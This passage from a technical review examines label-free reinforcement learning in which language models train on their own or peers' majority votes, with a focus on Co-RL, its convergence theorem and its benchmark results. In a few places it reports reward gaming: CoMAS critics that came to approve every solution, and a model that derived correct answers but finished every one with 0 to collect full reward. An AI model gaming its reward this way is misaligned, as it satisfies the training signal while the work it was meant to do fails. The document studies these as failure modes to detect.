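That low correlation also means that weak models are the most independent peers for strong ones. Hossain and colleagues convert error correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges,

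$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Six strong judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding the five weak judges raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote improved only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%. As with Phi and Qwen, independence helps little if the peer is seldom right when the other model is wrong.

Stronger models probably make more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions and two-way judgements, although tempting options and wrong labels exaggerate the trend. There is no clear sign of this in open-ended mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have a slightly higher kappa than the 3B pair (0.42 versus 0.38), but when both models are wrong, they give the same answer about as often (6.3% of the time, versus 6.5% for the 3B pair).

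### Why measuring pairs is not enough

A larger group of models can all be wrong together far more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of any two are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the number of wrong models is always 0 or 2, all three are never wrong together, but if it is always 1 or 3, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

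Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers fail on the same questions. On MATH-500, all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. When Chen asked the GPQA questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys. The models may also have given different wrong answers, but voting still cannot produce a correct answer that none of them gave.

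Groups of judges show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges contradicted the human label on 38 items from a single test of language understanding. That paper notes that differences in difficulty between items could also cause this clustering.

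### Does independence improve training?

If independent errors matter, a model should learn more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel and colleagues tested this by training larger models on the labels of smaller ones that had already learned the task. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the smaller models averaged 79.2% accuracy, and training on their labels raised the larger models' average from 75.1% to 82.5%.

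The larger student model gained more from its teacher when the two had been less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student reduced the correlation to −0.35, so much of the original relationship reflects how much better the teacher was. Goel and colleagues also looked at test questions that the teacher answered correctly but the student got wrong even after training on true labels. When the student learned from the teacher instead, it got 42.2% of these right, which suggests that the teacher passed on knowledge the student lacked.

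In *LLMs as a Jury*, a 1.5B Qwen model gained more on MATH-500 from its peers' consensus than from its own majority answers. The training method was simpler than reinforcement learning. The model writes eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems, keeps up to two whose answers match the target, and trains on those as ordinary text. The peers were Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B. For a 7B Qwen model, the changes in accuracy were:

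| Target answer | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Peers' consensus | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| Correct answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

The peers' advantage on MATH-500 disappears with the larger model. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes this to the larger model's own votes being more reliable. Another possible explanation is that the 1.5B model benefited from its peers' greater accuracy, since all three were larger than it, and not from the independence of their errors. The experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and independence because it includes no peer that is as accurate as these three but makes errors more similar to the 1.5B model's.

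Each figure also comes from a single training run. Of the three training targets, the correct answers produced the smallest gain on GSM8K, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. The 7B model had no instruction training and started at 50.5% on MATH-500, so part of every gain may come from learning how to present a solution. An instruction-trained 7B model that started at 76% did not improve with any of the targets, including the correct answers.

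## Two models trained on each other's majority votes

Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, which stayed fixed during training. In Co-RL, Yang and colleagues' method, both models learn at once, so each one's targets change as the other gets better or worse.

*Reinforced Co-Training* (2018) had already combined reinforcement learning with co-training, but used it only to choose which unlabelled examples two classifiers should label for each other. The classifiers also kept training on a small labelled set. Co-RL trains the models themselves with reinforcement learning and uses no labelled set.

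### The algorithm

For two language models, A and B, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 questions without their answers.
2. Let each model write 12 rollouts for every question.
3. Find each model's most common answer. If several answers tie, take the one that came up first.
4. Give each of A's rollouts a reward of 1 if it matches B's most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. Reward B's rollouts by A's most common answer in the same way.
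5. Update each model with GRPO, using only its own rollouts and rewards.

Both targets are set before either model is updated. The models share no weights and exchange only short answers, so they can differ in size, architecture and vocabulary. They can also read different versions of a question. In one variant, B gets a rewritten version, about twice as long, that puts the problem in a concrete scenario. For example, a question about the asymptotes of a graph becomes one about the temperature of a chemical reaction.

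Three models train in a ring, with model 1's majority vote as the target for model 2, model 2's for model 3, and model 3's for model 1. In tri-training, by contrast, two learners must agree on a label before it is used to train the third. Suppose three learners choose between two labels and are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. In tri-training, a learner gets a pseudo-label on the 68% of examples where the other two agree, and 6% of those pseudo-labels are wrong. In the ring, it gets a pseudo-label on every example, and 20% are wrong. The third model therefore adds variety to the ring but doesn't check the other models' answers.

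### What the exchange does on one question

Yang and colleagues analyse a single question with two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. Model A gives the correct answer with probability $p_A$ and model B with probability $p_B$. They leave out the terms that keep GRPO's updates small.

Suppose B's vote is correct, and a share $f$ of A's rollouts match it. GRPO gives those rollouts an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ and the others $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$. The effect is easiest to follow in A's log-odds, $\ln(p_A/(1-p_A))$. The gradient multiplies a correct rollout's advantage by $1-p_A$ and a wrong one's by $-p_A$, so the average push is

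$$f\sqrt{\tfrac{1-f}{f}}\,(1-p_A) + (1-f)\sqrt{\tfrac{f}{1-f}}\;p_A = \sqrt{f(1-f)}.$$

If B's vote is wrong, every advantage changes sign, and the push is $-\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Its size depends on A's own rollouts. When 3 of those 12 rollouts are correct, A's log-odds move by 0.43 times the learning rate, up if the majority of B's rollouts is right and down if it is wrong.

Let $V(p)$ be the probability that a model's majority vote is correct. The average direction of A's update is then $\varphi(p_B) = 2V(p_B) - 1$, which is positive when $p_B$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Because the models sample separately, the average update is the average direction times the average size:

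$$\frac{dp_A}{dt} = q(p_A)\,\varphi(p_B), \qquad \frac{dp_B}{dt} = q(p_B)\,\varphi(p_A).$$

Here $q(p) = \eta\,p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{f(1-f)}\big]$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the factor $p(1-p)$ converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability. Since $q$ is always positive, A improves exactly when B is more likely to be right than wrong, no matter how bad A is.

With a majority-vote reward, the direction and size of the update come from the same rollouts, and the average update has the same sign as $p - \tfrac12$, so a model that starts above one half ends up always right and one that starts below ends up always wrong. Ding had shown that the update moves in this direction for three rollouts, and Yang and colleagues prove it for any odd number. Their experiments use 12 rollouts, but a vote of 12 with random tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as a vote of 11.

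**Theorem.** If two models learn from each other's majority votes at the same rate, both end up always right when initially $p_A + p_B > 1$, and always wrong when initially $p_A + p_B < 1$.

If both models start on the same side of one half, they push each other further in that direction. The interesting case is when A starts above one half and B below, so that B's vote pulls A down while A's vote pulls B up. Whichever model reaches one half first changes sides, and after that they move together. To find out which one it is, Yang and colleagues define

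$$F(p) = \int_{1/2}^{p} \frac{\varphi(u)}{q(u)}\,du.$$

This is zero at one half and grows equally in both directions, so it measures how far a model is from changing sides. Both $F(p_A)$ and $F(p_B)$ change at the rate $\varphi(p_A)\varphi(p_B)$, so the difference between them stays constant. The model that starts closer to one half therefore reaches it first. The condition $p_A + p_B > 1$ means that the model on the wrong side starts closer.

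Two cases show both outcomes. In the first, A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.2. In the second, A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3. The table assumes that each vote includes enough rollouts for the more probable answer to always win. Time is in arbitrary units.

| Time | A from 0.9 | B from 0.2 | A from 0.6 | B from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
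| 2 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In the first case, mutual reward rescues B. A's accuracy falls to 0.75 because A learns from B's wrong votes until B's accuracy passes one half. In the second case, mutual reward ruins A, which would have become always right by learning from its own votes. B's accuracy rises to 0.39 before A's drops below one half, and then both get worse.

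The result depends on the learning rates being equal. If A learned at a third of B's rate in the second case, B would cross one half first and both models would end up right. A model that changes slowly keeps its influence for longer, whether it is right or wrong, as the teacher does in Co-rewarding.

In a ring of three models, wrong votes can spread from one model to the next. Suppose the models start at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, again with many rollouts. The 0.6 model that learns from the 0.3 model falls to 0.39. Its wrong votes then pull the other 0.6 model just below 0.5, before all three recover. Under tri-training's rule, the two models whose majority votes start out right would teach the third from the beginning, and neither of them would receive a wrong target.

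### More questions on which both are right

Yang and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that mutual reward enlarges the set of starting points that lead to the correct answer. This is true of the starting points from which both models end up right. With majority-vote rewards, both $p_A$ and $p_B$ have to be above one half, while with mutual reward only their average has to be. But the set from which both end up wrong grows by the same amount. If the starting points were spread evenly over all combinations of $p_A$ and $p_B$, the outcomes would be:

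| Outcome | Own majority vote | Each other's majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 25% | 50% |
| Exactly one right | 50% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 25% | 50% |

Each model would be right half the time under either method. Mutual reward makes the models agree, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on which starting points are common in practice.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two models. One answers correctly with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half, and the other model has these probabilities reversed. Each model starts with an average accuracy of 55%, which falls to 50% if they learn from their own votes and rises to 100% if they learn from each other's. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 instead, the average accuracy starts at 45%. Learning from their own votes again brings the models to 50%, but learning from each other's brings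 them to zero.

So mutual reward helps if the model that is right tends to be the more certain one when the two favour different answers. Some evidence for this comes from mathematics. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters repeated their most common answer to MATH-500 problems, and found that this consistency correlated strongly with accuracy (coefficients between 0.89 and 0.99). But that result compares each model only with itself. If one model is more certain than the other about everything, its answer will prevail in most disagreements, including those where it is wrong.

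### Which independence the theorem uses

The derivation multiplied an average direction by an average size, which requires A's rollouts to be independent of B's given the question and the models' weights. Running the models separately guarantees this. Two identical copies of one model would also meet the requirement, but they would gain nothing from the exchange because their probabilities would be equal, so $p_A + p_B$ would exceed 1 exactly when each was already above one half.

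Blum and Mitchell's assumption applied to the whole set of examples: among all course pages, a page's text had to give no further information about its links. Running the learners differently cannot guarantee this, and language models violate the nearest equivalent because they make errors on many of the same questions. The Co-RL theorem doesn't need the assumption because it treats one question at a time. When the models' errors overlap, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are low on the same questions, and the theorem predicts that both models will get worse on those questions.

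The condition on the two probabilities also looks like Blum and Mitchell's condition on noisy labels. In terms of errors, it is $(1-p_A) + (1-p_B) < 1$, while theirs was $\alpha + \beta < 1$. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were one rule's error rates on the two classes, and the student could do better than that rule by averaging out its mistakes over many examples. In the Co-RL theorem, nothing learned on one question carries over to another.

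Wilson and colleagues point out that earlier explanations of label-free training consider one prompt at a time. This is a large omission, because training on one question also changes a model's answers to others. They instead look at the whole batch and ask whether the reward errors have a component shared by many questions. If training on one question alone would lead a model to the wrong answer, updates from the rest of the batch may lead it to the right one. They may also lead it to the wrong answer on a question it would have learned correctly alone.

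### When there are more than two answers

The theorem treats all wrong answers as one, which makes it too pessimistic about open-ended questions. Suppose A gives the correct answer 40% of the time and B 30%, and neither model gives any single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. Their accuracies sum to only 0.7, but with enough rollouts both votes will be right and both models will improve, because the most common answer wins the vote even without a majority.

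When a question has only two possible answers, a wrong vote also gives every rollout the wrong reward. A wrong vote does less harm when the wrong answers are scattered, as in majority voting, because most of them still correctly get 0. He et al. call this a "lucky hit".

Open-ended questions also create a problem that the two-answer model can't show. Let 7 be the correct answer, and suppose the models answer as follows:

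| Answer | Model A | Model B | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 7 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 30% |

A's target is 9 and B's target is 12, so neither model is rewarded for the correct answer, even though it is the most common answer in their combined rollouts and would win a vote over all of them.

Yuan and colleagues use such a pooled vote. Four models from different developers answer each question, and each rollout's vote is weighted in proportion to its model's consistency. The winning answer becomes the target for all four models, so each model helps choose its own target, unlike in Co-RL. With only two possible answers, two models and many rollouts, this difference would not matter, because the pooled vote is also right exactly when $p_A + p_B > 1$. The weights would not matter either, because the answer favored by the model further from one half wins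 with or without them.

They trained on 700 problems from MATH, without the answers, and tested on four sets of competition mathematics. Each model's average score was 0.15 to 1.5 points higher after training on pooled votes than after training on its own majority vote. The difference was larger when the four models voted together. Their joint accuracy was 48.7% before training, 48.1% after each had trained on its own votes, and 50.9% after training on pooled votes. Training each model on its own votes seems to have reduced the variety within the group.

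### Results on seven tests

Yang and colleagues trained language models on the harder problems in MATH and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems, three sets of programming tasks, and GPQA. The table below shows average accuracy over the seven tests. Its last row comes from a single run in which the three models formed a ring.

| Source of the target answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
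|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.7% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| Correct answers | 47.4% | 43.0% | 47.2% |
| Own majority vote | 47.3% | 43.1% | 47.3% |
| Slowly updated teacher, as in Co-rewarding | 45.6% | 41.8% | – |
| Second copy of the same model | 48.7% | 42.7% | – |
| Model from the other family | 48.5% | 43.7% | – |
| Other family, one model reading rewritten questions | 49.3% | 43.9% | – |
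| Ring of all three models | 48.5% | 44.7% | 47.3% |

Another pair was Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Across the four models in the two pairs, average scores after Co-RL were 3.0 to 8.6 points higher than the starting model's, and 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than with the best method that used only a model's own outputs.

Most of the improvement over the starting model therefore doesn't depend on a peer, and part of it isn't in mathematical reasoning. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 40% of the total gain came from one programming test, HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 62.8% after training on mathematics alone. The untrained model answered without the chat format that the trained one used, so it may have lost many points because its answers were badly presented.

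The average advantage over majority-vote rewards was uneven across benchmarks. For Qwen, it was only 0.6 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH-500, and most of the rest came from a small competition set, a programming test and GPQA. Qwen's GPQA scores were all between 18% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama scored 5.0 points higher than with majority-vote rewards on MATH-500 and 3.6 higher on the competition set, but 2.6 lower on GPQA.

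Both 3B models scored lower when trained on correct answers than when trained with Co-RL. On MATH-500, Qwen scored higher even when trained on its own majority votes (66.4%) than on correct answers (64.6%), although correct answers should be the stronger signal, at least on problems like those in training. Most of the tests used a single answer per question, so differences of one or two points may not hold if the experiment is repeated.

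The comparison between partners only weakly supports the idea that a model learns more from a partner that makes different errors. Llama gained 1.0 point more from a Qwen partner than from a copy of itself, but Qwen did slightly better with its own copy. Under the theorem, a copy should add nothing at the start. The benefit to Qwen may come from the two copies diverging as they train on different rollouts, or it may be noise.

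The ring adds little for two of its three models. Qwen2.5-3B scores the same as it did when paired with Llama alone, and Qwen3-1.7B does no better than when trained on its own votes, while Llama gains another point.

### The same training budget

Co-RL trains two models, so a fair baseline should also use two. Yang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B separately, each on its own majority votes, and then pooled their answers. Every score here comes from a vote over eight answers, with four from each model when the two are pooled.

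| Model and target | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, own votes | 88.2% | 68.8% | 39.8% | 65.6% |
| Qwen, Llama's votes | 87.4% | 72.8% | 37.4% | 65.9% |
| Llama, own votes | 65.7% | 56.0% | 27.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama, Qwen's votes | 87.3% | 58.8% | 33.7% | 59.9% |
| Both combined, own votes | 88.2% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 64.9% |
| Both combined, each other's votes | 90.1% | 70.8% | 39.8% | 66.9% |

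When the two models vote together, training them on each other's majority votes beats training them separately by 2.0 points, so the gains probably don't come only from having a second model. The exchange makes almost no difference on average for Qwen alone, while Llama gains 10.1 points.

Llama's gain is partly suspect because its score after training on its own votes seems too low. Voting over eight answers normally raises accuracy, yet Llama scored 65.7% on GSM8K with voting, compared with the 77.9% reported for single answers in the main experiment. The model may have deteriorated later in that run, or the grading may have missed some of its answers. Either problem would also lower the reported combined result for separate training.

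The tendency for the weaker partner to gain more is clearer in models that read images. On mathematics problems with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 1.4 or 3.2 points higher, depending on the training set, when trained on votes from InternVL3.5-2B instead of its own. The stronger InternVL model changed by +0.4 and −0.2 points. In another pairing, a larger InternVL model gained 0.2 points and its weaker partner, Gemma-3-12B, gained 3.1. This fits the theorem if the stronger model is usually the more certain of the two when it is right, so that it improves its partner and is seldom made worse by it.

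### A comparison with models that judge each other

Peers can also supply rewards by criticising solutions. In the method of Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, one model proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes in it, and a third reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. The solver's reward is

$$r_{\text{solver}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r_{\text{solver}},$$

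so the critic earns more when the scorer accepts its objections. The scorer earns nothing for its verdict and only loses a point if its output has the wrong format. Chance decides which model takes which role at each step.

This opposition was essential. When Xue and colleagues removed the scorer, rewarded the solver for the critics' approval and rewarded the critics for agreeing with one another, the models came to approve every solution. Rewards rose towards the maximum, while accuracy fell below that of the untrained models. Critics can always agree by calling every solution correct. Models that have to match each other's open-ended answers have no such obvious choice, but they can still find one, as a model that answers 0 to everything shows.

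Yang and colleagues compared Co-RL with CoMAS using CoMAS's training problems (600 in mathematics, 600 in programming and 800 in science) and its seven tests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 56.9% before training, 58.9% with CoMAS and 63.0% with Co-RL. Co-RL used two models instead of CoMAS's four.

This lead is less reliable than it looks because Yang and colleagues took all the other methods' scores from the CoMAS paper instead of rerunning the methods. The lead over CoMAS also comes mostly from three tests, with MATH-500 (68.6% for Co-RL and 55.8% for CoMAS) and the two programming tests accounting for about 94% of it. On the remaining four tests, Co-RL averages 55.5% and CoMAS averages 55.0%.

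The programming scores also come from different procedures. In the CoMAS procedure, a model writes five drafts and then a final response, and a response that quotes several programs counts as correct if any of them passes. Yang and colleagues found that this added 7.3 points to the untrained model's score and 2.4 to that of their own model. They replaced the final response with a vote among programs that behave alike on example inputs, so their programming scores don't have that advantage but still aren't directly comparable with scores from the CoMAS procedure.

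The comparison also understates what majority-vote rewards can do. Xue and colleagues considered voting unworkable for the programming and science problems, so they used placeholder rewards there. As a result, their majority-vote model, which averaged 58.2%, had useful rewards on fewer than a third of the problems.

CoMAS provides separate evidence that a different partner helps. When Xue and colleagues trained Qwen with Llama instead of a second copy of Qwen, results improved in all four ways of using the trained models, by 2.1 to 2.8 points in three of them. As in Co-RL, though, changing the partner changes both how similar its errors are to Qwen's and how good it is at each task.

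### Small models and short answers

The largest language model in the Co-RL experiments has 8 billion parameters, and the largest model that accepts images has 12 billion. Stronger models are right more often, which should put more questions above the theorem's threshold, but they may also share more of their mistakes. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Mathematics also suits this method because a program can extract short answers and compare them. In other subjects, majority votes can be poor training targets. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained small Qwen models on majority votes over 16 responses. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on science questions, its reward rose sharply and then its performance fell. Training stayed stable only when a mathematics-specialised version of the model trained on mathematics problems.

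It is unclear whether a peer's votes would prevent this in science. In the CoMAS comparison, 40% of the training problems were scientific, but Co-RL raised accuracy only from 28.8% to 29.7% on GPQA and from 36.5% to 36.9% on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems.

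## What happens to wrong labels and disagreement during training

As learners train on each other's labels, they become more alike and gain less from the exchange. Wang and Zhou (2017) note that the process degenerates into self-training once the classifiers stop disagreeing, and prove that disagreement and error rates both stabilize after a number of rounds. If the initial labelled set is very large, the classifiers start out so accurate that they can hardly improve each other, and if it is very small, they pass on so many wrong labels that both may get worse.

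### Neural networks that drift together

Two neural networks trained on the same images have no separate views to keep them different. In *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition*, Qiao, Shen and colleagues (2018) trained networks to make the same predictions on unlabelled images, an objective that two identical networks would meet perfectly. To stop the networks from becoming identical, the researchers altered images slightly so that one network would misclassify them, and trained the other to resist those alterations, so that different images would fool each network.

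*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different problem, in which every training image has a label but many labels are wrong. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so a label that a network already fits well is probably correct. Co-teaching trains two networks. In each batch, each network picks the images whose labels it fits best, and the other trains on them. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) observed in *How Does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* that the two networks gradually converge, after which each is in effect choosing its own training images. Their successor method, Co-teaching+, first narrows each batch to the images on which the networks' predictions differ.

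Co-teaching+ uses labels from outside the two networks, so when the networks disagree about an image, a correct label can show which of them is right. Two language models that reward each other have no such labels, only their own votes. Training them only on questions where the votes differ would raise the share of wrong targets, because at least one of the two votes is wrong whenever they differ.

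### How much disagreement is left in Co-RL

Yang and colleagues measured how often the two models' majority answers matched at the end of training, and the figures are averages over four Qwen and Llama models. The last column is derived from the agreement rate. If at least one of the two votes is wrong whenever they differ, the average share of wrong targets is at least half the disagreement rate.

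| Source of the target | Final agreement | Wrong targets, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Own majority vote | 100% (by definition) | 0% |
| Second copy or same family | 79.8% | 10.1% |
| Model from another family | 68.4% | 15.8% |
| Other family, one model reading rephrased questions | 60.4% | 19.8% |

A good deal of disagreement about the problems persisted during training, especially between models from different families. Pairs from the same family quickly reached high agreement.

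The Co-RL theorem instead predicts that, with two possible answers, the models should eventually agree completely on every question, unless their initial probabilities of being right sum to exactly 1. Short training may be one reason for the difference, since the language models went through the training set only twice.

Further training may also fail to resolve some of the remaining disagreement. Suppose model A nearly always answers 12 and model B nearly always answers 9. If each gives the other's answer with a probability of 0.1%, only about 1.2% of groups of 12 rollouts will contain that answer. In all other groups every reward is 0, so neither model learns from the question. The agreement rate counts this question the same as one where the models are still correcting each other.

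### Does disagreement cause the gains?

Runs that ended with more disagreement had larger gains over majority-vote training. Across twelve runs (four models in three settings each), the correlation between final disagreement and gain was 0.88. Yang and colleagues used a repeated-measures correlation, which compares the settings within each model, so differences between the models don't explain the correlation.

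The settings differed in more than the amount of disagreement, though. For example, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average of 57.4% with Qwen2.5-3B as its partner and 58.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's errors are less similar to Qwen2.5-7B's, but Llama was also the more accurate partner before training, at 44.7% compared with 42.1%. In the setting with rephrased questions, one model trains on text written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which could help for reasons unrelated to disagreement.

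The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues measured agreement after training. If two models come to make the same mistakes for some other reason, they will show high agreement and a small gain. The twelve results may not be independent either. If each mixed pair trained once per setting, its two models share one agreement rate.

Other evidence suggests that variety isn't useful in itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compared how varied the solutions of Qwen and Llama models were during training on eight correctly labelled mathematics problems. Llama's solutions were more varied, but it improved less on new problems, and many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. The models that generalised better had more variety among the solutions whose reasoning supported the answer. The paper measured variety within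 each model, but the same could apply to two models, which can disagree because one is guessing.

### Late collapse and the answer 0

Co-RL's clearest advantage was stable training. When the models trained on their own majority votes instead, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy collapsed late in the run and Llama-3.1-8B's declined steadily. Both finished about 22 points lower on MATH-500 than with Co-RL. The two 3B models did not collapse.

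In the main results, the same comparison gives much smaller gaps, with 76.4% against 74.4% for Qwen and 55.6% against 51.0% for Llama. The majority-vote scores there presumably come from earlier checkpoints, before most of the damage. Someone without labelled test questions wouldn't know to stop training at that point, which is why Wang and colleagues report accuracy only at the end of training. In practice, Co-RL's stability may therefore matter more than its small lead in best scores.

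The same thing happened with models that read images. On one training set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score, initially 51.9%, fell to 48.0% when it trained on its own votes and rose to 54.4% when it trained with InternVL3.5-8B.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a collapse like the one in the Co-rewarding experiments, where a model worked out 142 but answered 0. Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions with its own majority votes as targets. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that preparing a sucrose solution required 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the correct formula, $\tau_0/k$, for the maximum speed of a wheel under a torque $\tau_0$ with friction proportional to speed, and again answered 0. All its rollouts gave 0, so they all earned the full reward.

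The model could evidently still solve these problems, but had learned to end every solution with 0. Such a habit probably reinforces itself more than an ordinary mistake does. If 12 wins the vote on one question, the update should do little to make 12 more common on others. But the model can finish with 0 on any question, so each vote that 0 wins can make it more common on all the others. Once every rollout gives 0, the reward can no longer move the model away from it.

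This problem can be detected only by comparing answers across questions. Dasgupta and colleagues' bound on agreement already excludes learners that give every example the same label. A similar check for language models would count how often the same answer wins the vote on unrelated questions, without needing to know the correct answers. The self-checking in *CoVerRL* might also help, because a solution that derives 68.4 grams and then answers 0 contradicts itself. However, the checks could also deteriorate.

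### Could two models settle on 0 together?

The Co-RL theorem applies to any two answers, so one can use it to study this habit. Suppose two models work out the same answer to a question, and each then gives either that answer or 0. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their probabilities of giving the answer they worked out. If the models reward each other, both end up giving that answer when $p_A + p_B > 1$ and 0 when $p_A + p_B < 1$.

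Suppose model A has fallen to $p_A = 0.3$. If it trained on its own votes, it would end up answering 0 every time. A partner with $p_B = 0.8$ would pull it back, but one with $p_B = 0.6$ would drift toward 0 with it. A peer therefore protects against a habit that only one model has, provided the habit isn't too strong. If both models have the habit, the exchange reinforces it.

Two copies of one model seem more likely to develop the same habit than models from different families. If model A drifts towards answering 0 and model B towards answering 1, their answers don't match and neither habit earns a reward. But 0 is a natural default answer for any model, so different training data may not be enough to prevent a shared habit. Models can converge on a useless convention. When the critics in CoMAS earned rewards for agreeing with one another, they came to approve every solution.

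Co-RL's final agreement rates suggest that none of its pairs had reached this state, since two models that both answer 0 to everything would agree on every question. But the runs were short: MATH has 12,500 problems in all, so two passes in batches of 128 take fewer than 200 steps, whereas the answer-0 model collapsed after about 500. Co-RL outlasted majority-vote training over the same period, but this doesn't show that it would remain stable for much longer.

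### When wrong labels cancel out

Wrong labels often do little harm. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority votes, and the model improved even though those votes were right for only about a third of the questions at the start. In their account, the wrong labels in a batch matter only if they push the model in the same direction.

They compared the update from majority votes, $G_{\text{mv}}$, with the one that correct answers would give for the same rollouts, $G_{\text{gold}}$:

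$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $\beta$ is the share of the correct update that is lost, which mostly acts like a lower learning rate. The remainder, $E_\perp$, is at right angles to the correct update and moves the model in a wrong direction.

Let $R$ be the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{gold}}$, and suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have a wrong majority. If the sideways error on one of these questions is as large as a typical correct update, then

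$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $\rho_g$ measures how well the correct updates from different questions line up, and $\rho_e$ does the same for the errors. Both are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The table shows $R$ when half of the majority answers are wrong and $\rho_g = 0.022$, the value that Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority:

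| Questions per batch | Errors unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors as aligned as the correct updates ($\rho_e = 0.022$) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 2,560 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Unrelated errors cancel out as the batch grows, even if half of the labels are wrong. In this example, errors with a common direction keep $R$ at 0.50 or higher, however large the batch.

In the starting model, the majority-vote errors were about as unrelated as those of a random reward, with an average alignment of at most 0.0004. Alignment remained low at steps 10 and 20. For five models from the Qwen and Llama families, Wilson and colleagues also estimated which way the update would point with a very large batch. Majority votes and correct answers gave the same direction, within the margin of error.

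They then added errors to the correct rewards in two ways. One flipped rewards at random, and the other flipped the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. Alignment is 1 if the resulting update points in the correct direction and −1 if it points in the opposite direction. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong rewards | Alignment with the correct update |
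|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

When 20% of the rewards are wrong, the update is still right on average unless the errors follow a rule, in which case it is mostly wrong.

This closely resembles the classical theory of label noise. If chance flips each reward with probability $\varepsilon$, the average update (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) is

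$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}.$$

The bound for learning from randomly mislabelled examples contained the same factor, $1-2\eta$. In both cases, random noise weakens the signal without changing its direction, and more data makes up for the loss. Blum and Mitchell had to assume conditional independence to get noise of this kind. The measurements suggest that majority votes are wrong for different reasons on different questions, which has a similar effect even though the errors are not random. The length rule's errors, however, have a pattern that the learner can pick up, as the "handouts" rule's errors did when it flagged mainly laboratory courses.

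*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tested a harsher kind of noise, replacing correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer to the same question. Qwen models trained on mathematics or science kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models got worse once half were wrong, although their training rewards on mathematics stayed almost as high as with correct answers. The Llama models had apparently memorised the wrong answers, so the cancelling of errors across questions doesn't protect every model.

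### How far the cancelling goes

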